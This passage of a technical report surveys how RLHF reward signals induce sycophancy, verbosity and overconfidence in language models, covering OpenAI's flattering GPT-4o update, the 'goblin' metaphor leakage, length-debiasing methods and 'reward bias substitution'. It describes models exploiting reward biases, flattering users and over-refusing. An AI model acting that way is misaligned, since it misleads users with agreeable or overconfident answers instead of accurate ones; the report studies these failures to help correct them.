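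OpenAI's explanation involves the weighting of rewards. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The covariance formula shows how this could happen. If a developer moves a small amount of weight δ from the primary reward to the reward for user feedback, average sycophancy changes by roughly

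δ · ( Cov(sycophancy, user feedback) − Cov(sycophancy, primary reward) ) / β

If users tend to like agreement, the first covariance is positive. If the primary reward penalises agreement, the second is negative, and because it is subtracted, both parts of the change would push the model towards sycophancy. This explanation is plausible but unmeasured, since OpenAI hasn't published the weights or the covariances and called its own account an early assessment.

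OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user data, which it later called the wrong decision. If people prefer flattering models, as in the *Science* study, then choosing the version users like will tend to favour a sycophantic update. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch. Neither of its posts gives sycophancy scores for the two versions, so the size of the change is unknown.

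In December 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT settings that let users choose more, less or default warmth and enthusiasm, about a month after it introduced styles such as Professional, Candid and Quirky, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says users can "keep the same capabilities" while adjusting the tone, a claim that The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* also attributes to the company.

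Whether the claim is true depends partly on what counts as a capability. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, warm versions of most models kept their scores on maths and general knowledge but gave more wrong answers in conversation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the settings probably work as an extension of custom instructions. If so, the closest evidence is the test in which two models were told to be warm, and accuracy on plain questions rose in one and fell in the other. To find out what happens in ChatGPT, someone would have to ask it the same factual questions at each setting, including some from users who are upset or mistaken.

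OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless side effect of training a personality. The company's models developed a habit of using goblins and other creatures as metaphors, which it traced to training for a style called Nerdy. A reward intended to encourage that style gave higher scores to replies with creature metaphors. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's audit, which found that in 76.2% of the datasets the reward scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same problem. The reward and the creature words therefore covaried within a prompt, and this kind of covariance predicts leakage.

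The habit also spread to replies in other styles. OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition, but it says that behaviour learned through reinforcement learning may not stay in the condition where it was rewarded, and that later training can spread it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that Nerdy replies were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions. On average, a Nerdy reply therefore had nearly 80 times as many mentions as a reply in another style, but a third of all mentions were still in those other replies. Some of these would have appeared anyway, for example in answers to questions about fantasy games. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward.

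## Removing an unwanted attribute from the reward

OpenAI dealt with the goblins by dropping the reward that favoured them. A developer can't drop a helpfulness reward just because it also favours long replies, so researchers have tried to take out the unwanted attribute and keep the rest. They have done this in the labels that people give, in the reward model, in the scores it produces and in the training objective. Most of the work is about length, and nearly all of it assumes that the true quality of a reply doesn't depend on how long it is. (Removing length can also make a reward model rely more on some other shortcut, which the next section covers.)

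### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Raters who have to give one verdict on a useful but dangerous reply must decide for themselves how much each quality matters. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead had raters mark each reply as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then rank the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asked how to become a serial killer, a full answer would probably rank above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness.

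The two attributes can still be correlated when raters label them separately. On a prompt like this one, the separate labels show a clear negative correlation, whereas a single label would reflect whatever compromise the rater made. By the covariance formula, training on the helpfulness reward alone would still make harmful answers more common, but the developer can now use the second score to counter this.

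Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels give the cost a meaningful zero, with unsafe replies above it and safe ones below. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. In practice it maximises

reward − λ · cost

and adjusts λ as it goes. If the average cost is over the limit, λ rises, and if it is under, λ falls.

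They applied the method to Alpaca-7B three times, collecting new labels each time. The share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness.

It is unclear how much of this came from the labels. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, modestly more than the 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Ordinary PPO on the single preferences improved helpfulness notably and harmlessness much less, but this comparison changed both the labels and the training method. Dai and colleagues also kept both models and fixed λ at seven values from 0.01 to 100. No fixed value did as well as the adjustable one, so part of the benefit comes from adjusting λ. The same group's *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) again found that separate labels beat single ones, on three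 generations of Alpaca models, but it also changed the labels and the training method together.

The method assumes that raters can judge one quality without being swayed by the other. Raters at first found it hard to separate the two, so the researchers wrote guides explaining the distinction. The same people gave both rankings, so a halo effect could still occur, as seems to have happened in HelpSteer2.

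The limit applies to the average cost, so very safe replies can offset a harmful one. In the last two rounds, the average had to be −3 or lower, so nine replies at −4 and one at +3 would pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit.

### A second model that absorbs length

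Raters may still be influenced by length even when asked to ignore it. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) left the labels alone and trained two reward models together. The main one had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input so that it couldn't follow the meaning well. Training multiplies the two models' outputs (a "product of experts") and fits the result to raters' choices. The small model should pick up whatever is easy to detect without understanding the text, mainly length, so the main model gains nothing by learning it too. The developer then discards the small model and uses the main one for PPO.

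The correlation between reward and length fell only partly, from 0.39 to 0.30 with BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 with LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 with Alpaca. The effect on the trained models was larger. PPO lengthened Alpaca's replies by 34% with an ordinary reward model and by 14% with the new one. Counting a tie as half a win, human raters preferred the replies of the model trained with the new reward model to those of ordinary PPO 57.5% of the time, and to those of the model before PPO 54.2% of the time, so ordinary PPO may have made this model slightly worse. Shen and colleagues say that the method reduces length bias without necessarily eliminating it, and that their human evaluation was small.

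The method needs the small model to learn length and little else, but the paper's tables seem inconsistent on whether it did. In one, the small model chooses the preferred reply about 66.7% of the time, nearly as often as the main model. Another gives 56.4% for a model of its size. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that people preferred the longer reply in 58% of pairs in a test set drawn from the same data. If the 66.7% is right, the small model had learned a good deal besides length, and training would have pushed the main model less to learn those other things.

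### ODIN's two heads

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, told the second scorer explicitly what to learn. Their reward model has one body and two linear outputs, or heads. The quality head gives a score q and the length head gives a score ℓ. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- A ranking loss, which is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to q + ℓ.
- A length loss, |corr(q, length)| − corr(ℓ, length), which is lowest when q is uncorrelated with length and ℓ tracks it perfectly.
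- An orthogonality loss, the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weights, which pushes the heads to read different features.

A model could satisfy the last two terms by setting the quality head's weights to zero, so the researchers fix the size of the weights. After training, they discard ℓ and use q as the reward.

"ODIN: Disentangled Reward Mitigates Hacking in RLHF" trains a reward model to give each response two scores, one for quality (q) and one for length, and uses only q for reinforcement learning. The model was trained on 22,065 comparisons from the Open Assistant dataset. On held-out data, the correlation between q and length was −0.03, and accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for a standard reward model.

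The overall accuracy averages two opposite changes. When people had preferred the longer reply, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. When they had preferred the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. People preferred the longer reply in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer reply higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN did so in about 73%. ODIN therefore still favoured longer replies more often than the raters did, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length.

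ODIN computes the correlation between reward and length over a batch of replies to many different prompts. This can hide a preference for the longer reply within each prompt, so replies may keep growing even when the correlation over the batch is zero.

Chen and colleagues judged the trained models by plotting score against length. For each model they recorded its average reply length and a win score from GPT-4,

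50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons

against the starting model, so 50 means no change. They trained many models with each method and compared the best score each method reached at each length. This guards against a judge that likes long replies, because a method has to win at the same length. ODIN's best scores were higher than those of PPO with an ordinary reward model at every length from about 210 tokens up (the starting model wrote about 220). That held even when the PPO runs used a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. Eight students comparing replies of similar length also preferred the ODIN models, by a margin that grew with length. Scores on four standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a gain of about two points on TruthfulQA over the starting model.

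The length loss penalizes any correlation between the quality score and length, even when longer answers are better. On questions where the better answer is usually longer, such as requests for instructions with many steps, ODIN would make the quality score less accurate.

### Subtracting verbosity from the score

Correcting the scores afterwards is cheaper than changing how the reward model learns. ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built on Llama 3 8B, predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network reads the prompt and decides how much weight each rating gets. Most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity, and since the weights can't be negative, any mixture of them would be too. ArmoRM therefore replaces each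 rating rᵢ with

rᵢ − λᵢ · (verbosity rating)

and chooses λᵢ so that the result has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

For four replies to one prompt, if the correlation is Pearson's, λ is again the covariance of the two ratings divided by the variance of the verbosity rating.

| Reply | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Helpfulness − 0.6 × verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
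| B | 2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2.2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

- Both ratings average 2.5. The differences from the average are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for verbosity, and −0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 for helpfulness.
- Multiplying them pairwise gives 0.75 four times, which adds up to 3. The squared verbosity differences add up to 5.
- λ is 3/5 = 0.6, and the correlation before the correction is also 0.6.

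The corrected scores have zero correlation with verbosity. Their rank correlation with verbosity, the measure ArmoRM uses, is also zero. Their variance is 64% of the original, which matches the fraction 1 − ρ² from the covariance formula. The best and worst replies keep their ranks, but A and D swap places.

Whether the swap is right depends on whether D's extra words helped the reader, and the scores alone can't settle that.

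Subtracting a multiple of verbosity also removes only the linear part of its relationship with the reward. If the four helpfulness ratings had been 1, 3, 3 and 1, the covariance and λ would both be zero, and the reward would still be highest for replies of medium length.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. The ordinary reward model whose backbone it reuses scored 83.6. This comparison covers the whole system, including its 19 ratings and prompt-dependent weights, so it doesn't show what the verbosity correction contributed.

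### Fitted length curves

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, replaced the straight line with a curve. They assume that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + b(length of y)

To estimate b at a given length, the method fits a line to the rewards of replies of similar length, with more weight on the closest ones, and takes the line's value at that length. It then refits with less weight on outliers. Each reply's corrected score is its reward minus the estimate of b at its length. This requires no retraining, and correcting 300,000 replies took 30 seconds on one processor.

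The correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Scores rose more for models with a strong length bias and hardly changed for those with a weak one. Using the corrected rewards to choose training pairs for DPO raised length-controlled win rates in all four tested combinations of language model and reward model. The same procedure worked on a bias towards markdown formatting, so it could in principle remove any attribute that a program can score.

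Huang and colleagues state that their method requires the bias to change smoothly with length, enough replies near every length, and the same average true quality at every length. The last condition is doubtful. The method subtracts a curve of the average reward at each length, so if long replies deserve higher rewards, it also subtracts the extra reward they deserve. The curve also averages over all prompts, although a 300-word reply may be padding for one prompt and too short for another.

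Zhao and colleagues fit the curve of reward against length with a small neural network that predicts a reply's reward from its length alone. Their method, FiMi-RM, then continues training the reward model on people's choices, with an added penalty for any correlation between its rewards and the network's predictions. It switches between training the two models every eight steps, so that the curve is updated as the reward model changes. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for longer replies. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too weak for short replies or too harsh for long ones.

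Their experiments also compare the older methods on newer models. They trained each reward model on preferences from HH-RLHF, used it to label pairs for DPO, and had GPT-4 compare the model before and after DPO. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The third column of numbers combines the two accuracies with the 58% of test pairs in which people preferred the longer reply.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer reply preferred | Accuracy, shorter reply preferred | Scores the longer reply higher | Length-controlled win rate after DPO | Average length after DPO (tokens) |
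|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% | 62.2% | 174 |

ODIN and the length penalty did little in this test. Their win rates were within a point of the ordinary reward model's, which is less than the sampling error on about 800 instructions. FiMi-RM scored the longer reply higher about as often as people preferred it, and using it led to shorter replies and a win rate at least three points higher. On Gemma2-9B its lead after DPO was smaller, 59.5% against 58.0% for ODIN. With best-of-8 sampling it led ODIN by about one point on Qwen and three on Gemma.

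ODIN looked much better in its own paper, which used a different base model, different preference data and PPO. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, so neither result is neutral. The length-controlled win rate also removes the effect of length by regression, so it shares the methods' assumption that the right correlation between reward and length is zero. Zhao and colleagues question that assumption themselves, because people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and users sometimes ask for more detail.

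One option is to vary the correction by prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, ALBM (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) adds a prompt analyser that adjusts the weighting of the reward for each prompt. The reward could then favour length for an essay request but not for a factual question. This works only if the prompt indicates how long the answer should be, and not every prompt does.

### A length term in DPO

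DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the objective. They start from the usual KL-penalised training and subtract α times the reply's length in tokens from the reward. Solving for the reward as in ordinary DPO gives β log(π/π₀) + α · length, plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. The number that DPO feeds into the Bradley–Terry formula for a winning reply y₁ and a losing reply y₂ becomes

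β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) + α · (length of y₁ − length of y₂)

If the winner is longer, the last term already accounts for part of its win, so the model learns less from the pair. At the start of training, when π equals π₀, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01 and a length difference of 50 tokens, the last term lowers the weight to 0.38 if the winner is longer and raises it to 0.62 if the winner is shorter.

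Park and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model with HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries. In HH-RLHF, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, but ordinary DPO produced replies about twice as long as either. The length term brought replies close to their length before DPO. At the same β, it did not significantly change how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to the dataset's preferred ones. Ordinary DPO can also produce short replies when a high β keeps the model close to its starting point. Compared with those models at matched length, the length term raised the win rate by nearly 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on the summaries.

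With ordinary DPO, replies nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked there. Adding the length term kept the win rate improving for two passes and produced a better final model whose replies were almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO learns length first because it is easy and never gets to the harder features.

The length term subtracts the same amount per token for every prompt, so it penalizes long answers even when the prompt needs one. The developer also has to choose α. Park and colleagues note that the method needs an explicit formula for the unwanted attribute. Flattery, for example, has no such formula.

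They treated β log(π/π₀) as the reward that DPO had implicitly learned and measured how it varied with length. Their most important finding was that length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in this reward on replies that the trained models wrote themselves, even for models trained with the length term. On replies from the preference data, the relationship was weak or absent, and with a large α it was negative, so a correction fitted to that data would have removed almost none of the bias.

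Part of that 30% to 46% would appear even without any preference for length. The implicit reward is the sum of log(π/π₀) over the tokens in a reply. When the trained model writes the reply, each token adds a positive amount on average, because that average is a KL divergence. Longer replies therefore have more implicit reward because they have more tokens. Zhao and colleagues mention SamPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for this accumulation.

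The general problem doesn't depend on that detail, since training moves a model towards replies that were rare in the original data. Chen and colleagues make the same point about PPO, where the covariance between reward and length keeps changing as the model's replies change. A correction estimated once, such as ArmoRM's λ, can therefore go out of date during training. For DPO, Huang and colleagues used more relevant replies, fitting their curve to five per instruction from the model they were about to train. But those replies also date from before training, so they can't show how the reward scores the longer ones the model may write afterwards.

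## Why removing one bias can strengthen another

A length penalty can shorten a model's replies and also make the model worse at answering questions. Lamparth and colleagues found this when they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with reinforcement learning and charged it for length:

training reward = reward model's score − λ · (tokens in the reply)/100

Skywork's Llama 8B reward model scored the replies. At λ = 8, a 200-token reply loses 16 points. The training algorithm, GRPO, sampled four replies to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The researchers trained the model four times at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8, using a different random seed each time.

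They then asked each model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, each requiring an answer and the probability that it was right. Another language model checked the answers. They also ran 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a test in which the user challenges the model's answer. The table gives the averages.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
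| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence predicts a right answer (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers dropped when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At λ = 8, replies were 17% shorter than at λ = 0, trivia accuracy was 15 points lower and stated confidence was 4 points higher. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, and sycophancy scores showed no consistent change. Training without the penalty (λ = 0) did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused these changes, not reinforcement learning in general. The trivia test needs only a short answer and a number, so shorter replies probably don't explain the drop in accuracy.

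Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where a developer removes one bias from a reward and training then exploits another feature correlated with it. They draw on earlier findings that models tend to write longer, hedged replies when unsure, and that reward models give higher scores to replies that express more confidence. In their explanation, penalizing length lowers the reward for hedged replies, so training favors confident ones more often. They didn't test whether the reward for confidence caused the change.

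Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 24 points to 43, and lost accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points. Lamparth and colleagues also cite *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), an audit of the same reward model, which found that it gave higher scores to replies with invented supporting details. Training with this bias could also lower accuracy, but only if the penalty made the effect worse, since training without the penalty did no harm.

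### How strong the penalty was

The researchers set λ by hand and didn't fit it to the reward model's own preference for length. Without a penalty, training lengthened replies by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 brought them back to about the starting length. At that setting, trivia accuracy was 52%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 57% that includes the starting model's 56%. The harm is clear only at λ = 8, where replies were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues think four runs were too few to detect the effect at λ = 4. They may be right, because accuracy, confidence and calibration had all moved slightly in the harmful direction.

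A developer who only wants to stop replies from growing might therefore face a small trade-off, while one who wants replies shorter than the model naturally writes would face a larger one. Training also cut replies off at 256 tokens, so the unpenalised model's replies had little room to grow. With a higher limit, there could have been a larger length bias to remove.

The interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%. Sampling 1,000 questions would account for only about 3 points either way, so the four runs must have differed considerably, and some may have lost little accuracy.

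The experiment also used only one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The closest evidence from another group is in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues discuss. That study applied the same kind of length penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The win rate still fell late in training, and the models still refused too often. But the study gave only examples of the refusals and didn't compare their frequency with that of a model trained without the penalty, so it shows that a length penalty can leave another fault in place, not that it makes the fault worse.

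An earlier image recognition paper, *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023), reported that training a classifier to ignore one shortcut can make it rely more on others.

### Why the check passes

The theory starts with what it means for a reward to rely on a feature. Take a fixed set of replies, such as a benchmark's, and measure the length, stated confidence and other features of each one. Then find the weights that best reproduce the reward:

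reward ≈ g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence + …

Each weight measures how much the reward relies on a feature. The basic correction subtracts g₁ · length from the reward. Repeating the fit on the same replies then gives a weight of exactly zero for length and the old weights for everything else. On the data used to derive it, the correction therefore always appears to remove the reliance on length without side effects.

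Training, however, uses the model's own replies, in which the features may be related differently. Suppose a reward model scores a reply by adding up its length, stated confidence and accuracy, but users care only about accuracy. Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Among that model's replies to a prompt, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because the model hedges at length when unsure, and +0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

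By the covariance formula, training moves the average of each feature at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, divided by β. If the features are normally distributed, the covariances don't change during training, so the formula gives the whole shift. With β = 1, confidence moves by −0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5 under the original reward and by 1 without the length term.

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Original reward | Length removed |
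|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Accuracy | +1.3 | +1.0 |

Removing the points for length makes confidence rise twice as far, even though the reward gives as many points for confidence as before. Longer replies were less confident, so rewarding length had limited that rise. Longer replies were also more accurate, so accuracy loses the gain that came from rewarding length.

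### Naming the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues judge a fix by how true quality and every other spurious feature change between the model trained on the original reward and the one trained on the fixed reward. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about true quality once the other features are known.

- Success: quality rises, and no other spurious feature changes.
- Contaminated success: quality rises, but another spurious feature changes.
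- Bias substitution: another spurious feature changes, and quality falls or stays the same.
- Overcorrection: quality falls, and no other spurious feature changes.
- No effect: neither changes.

Any change in another spurious feature counts, in either direction, so a length fix that also made a model less flattering would be contaminated at best. That seems harsh, but the reduced flattery would still be leakage as this report uses the term.

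The λ = 8 result is substitution if stated confidence is a spurious feature, and overcorrection if it isn't. Lamparth and colleagues treat it as spurious, but their definition excludes features that carry some information about quality, and stated confidence did predict which trivia answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.72 at λ = 0. Users get the same wrong answers either way, but a weaker penalty can sometimes fix overcorrection, while substitution also requires some control over the second feature.

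### One benchmark, four outcomes

Suppose a team publishes a reward model with a length fix, and four other teams use it to train four different starting models, with the same benchmark for all four. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the outcomes can still differ. Their proof uses a reward like the one above and four starting models that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The table follows their proof, using numbers that match the example.

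| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence from the fix | Change in accuracy from the fix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The paper's own version has a positive correlation between length and confidence, so there the fix lowers confidence.)

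No score computed on the benchmark can distinguish the four cases, because the calculation doesn't use the starting model. This is true of ranking accuracy, win rates and any combination of them, even if you know the true quality of every reply in the benchmark. Adding more replies or features doesn't help.

This proof shows that such starting models can exist, but not how often a benchmark misleads in practice. Benchmark scores are still informative. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with results under PPO.

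The proof also assumes that the benchmark's replies don't come from the starting model. If they do and β is known, a developer can reweight them by e^(r/β), as in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' estimator, and predict both changes without training. Lamparth and colleagues concede this, but warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours replies that the starting model rarely writes.

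With a curved reward, the choice of checking data can change the fix. Lamparth and colleagues add the square of length to a reward like the one above. On replies of average length, the reward rises with length, and the fix subtracts 1.0 × length. On replies that average 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the fitted weight is −1.4, so the same method adds 1.4 × length. Starting from the same model, the first fix lowers average quality by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14.

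Another weakness of rank-based scores is that they ignore the size of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the earlier example, this would cut the share of detailed answers from 93% to 65%. Subtracting a feature such as length usually changes the spread of the rewards, so some of the apparent effect of removing length may come from this change of scale.

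A second theorem shows that the outcome can always be identified if we also have replies from the model trained on the original reward and the model trained on the fixed one. This is true almost by definition, since the outcomes are defined as differences between those two models. But the theorem assumes that we know the true quality of each reply and have a complete list of the spurious features, and preference data provide neither. In their experiment, Lamparth and colleagues use trivia accuracy to stand in for true quality.

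The same reasoning covers DPO, where Park and colleagues' length term has the same form as the penalty in the experiment.

### Two length corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections. Huang and colleagues subtract a fitted curve of reward against length, and Fein and colleagues remove a length direction from the reward model's activations. For each prompt, Llama 3.2 1B generated 64 replies and the reward model picked the best one. The correlations below are between reward and length among replies to the same prompt, on 512 AlpacaEval instructions. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the corrected reward model's picks with the uncorrected model's, so 50% means no difference.

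| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve subtracted | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
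| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

When replies to all the prompts were pooled, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and reply length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and all four newer reward models ended up preferring shorter replies. The correlation was originally about three times as large in the pooled replies as within prompts. This suggests that most of it came from differences between prompts, so a curve fitted to all of them subtracted too much within each one.

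On school maths problems from GSM8K, the error was in the opposite direction. After the curve was subtracted, all five reward models gave higher scores to longer replies to the same problem, and for the four newer models the correlation with length was stronger than before. Harder problems probably get longer answers that are more often wrong, which would make the fitted curve fall with length, so subtracting it would reward length within each problem. The accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the Allen Institute's reward model and changed by less than a percentage point with the other four.

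The retest is good evidence that a correction can pass its own check but fail to correct the preference that training acts on. It is only weak evidence of harm, since the win rates for the subtracted curve are all within two percentage points of 50%. The researchers also used one untuned setting for every reward model, as the original implementation does, so tuning the setting for each model might have given better results. The retest does not show substitution, because the researchers did not measure confidence, sycophancy or any other feature of the chosen replies.

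Removing the length direction did better, with a win rate above 50% on four of the five reward models. It also produced the largest loss in the table, 46.2%. The Allen Institute's model was the only one that already scored shorter replies higher, so removing the direction took away a penalty on length instead of a bonus. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer worked on both this comparison and the method that did better.

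### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues searched 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning for the evidence that their second theorem requires. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the corrections of Huang and Fein, the fall appears in the retest above. Twelve others found that quality rose in the outputs of trained models or of best-of-N sampling, but they reported too few other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 didn't measure changes in output quality.

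None of the 30 reported enough to establish a clean success, and none measured stated confidence in the outputs. This missing evidence doesn't show that the fixes failed. The standard is also new, devised by the researchers themselves, and it requires a declared list of spurious features that earlier authors had little reason to write down.

### Length and sycophancy in eight models

Substitution can happen only between features that are already correlated. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and sycophancy in a public dataset of language model replies to Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept only the posts where Reddit users had blamed the poster, which left 14,375 replies from eight models. An LLM judge had marked whether each reply endorsed the poster's actions.

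Endorsing replies were 124.5 characters (about twenty words) shorter on average, after allowing for differences between models and between posts (95% interval 109 to 140). This makes sense because telling people that they behaved badly usually takes some explanation. The models had also given a separate yes-or-no verdict on each post, which was not reliably linked to the length of the reply.

A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement. But the dataset has only one reply per model to each post, so the link between length and endorsement comes from comparing replies by different models or to different posts. Training responds to the covariance of length and endorsement among one model's replies to the same prompt, which these data can't show. Sycophancy didn't change reliably in the length-penalty experiment, but that experiment measured how often the model dropped a correct answer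 under pressure, not endorsement. The starting model already dropped 65% of its correct answers, which left limited room for an increase.

### What to check after a fix

Lamparth and colleagues turn the theory into advice for anyone who claims to have removed a bias from a reward:

- Train a model briefly on the fixed reward, or use best-of-N sampling, and compare its outputs with those from the original reward.
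- Report the change in quality together with the changes in length, stated confidence and sycophancy at the least.
- Measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
- Measure the reward's link with length among replies to the same prompt.
- Publish the spread of the rewards before and after the fix.
- Repeat the test on at least two starting models from different families.
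- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the fix. If one of them raises quality above the unfixed level, the fix was too strong. If none does, it removed something useful.

Their own training experiment meets only part of this list. It used one starting model and two penalty strengths, neither of which raised trivia accuracy. By the last test, that would suggest length was linked to something useful, though a penalty below λ = 4 might have done better.

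The advice is easy to follow for best-of-N sampling, which needs no training. Deciding which features to check is harder. Lamparth and colleagues say that passing every check rules out substitution only among the measured features. OpenAI, for example, probably would not have thought to include goblins. An automated search like Pope and colleagues', run on replies from the models trained with and without the fix, could suggest features that nobody had listed.

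## Training and editing models for independent control

Correcting the reward changes what a model is trained to do, but the training algorithm still determines which parts of the model change. Chang and colleagues' training on the steering error did not restrict those parts either, and afterwards about the same share of the model's movement was in attributes it had not been asked to change. In other methods, the developer first assigns each attribute its own directions in the model's weights or activations, then lets training or steering for that attribute move the model only along them.

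The premise is that if two changes are geometrically independent, usually meaning at right angles, their effects on behaviour will also be independent. That would follow if the rest of the model were linear and read each attribute along its own direction. In a real model, a change at one layer passes through many nonlinear layers before it affects the text, and those layers can make the effects of two perpendicular changes interact. The premise therefore needs testing for each model and pair of attributes.

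### Stating the values that should stay still

The simplest approach sets attributes through labels in the prompt and uses no geometry. A SteerLM prompt lists a value for every labelled attribute, so a developer can raise the humour value and leave the others unchanged. In principle, the other attributes of the reply should stay the same, because the model learns what replies look like at each combination of labels.

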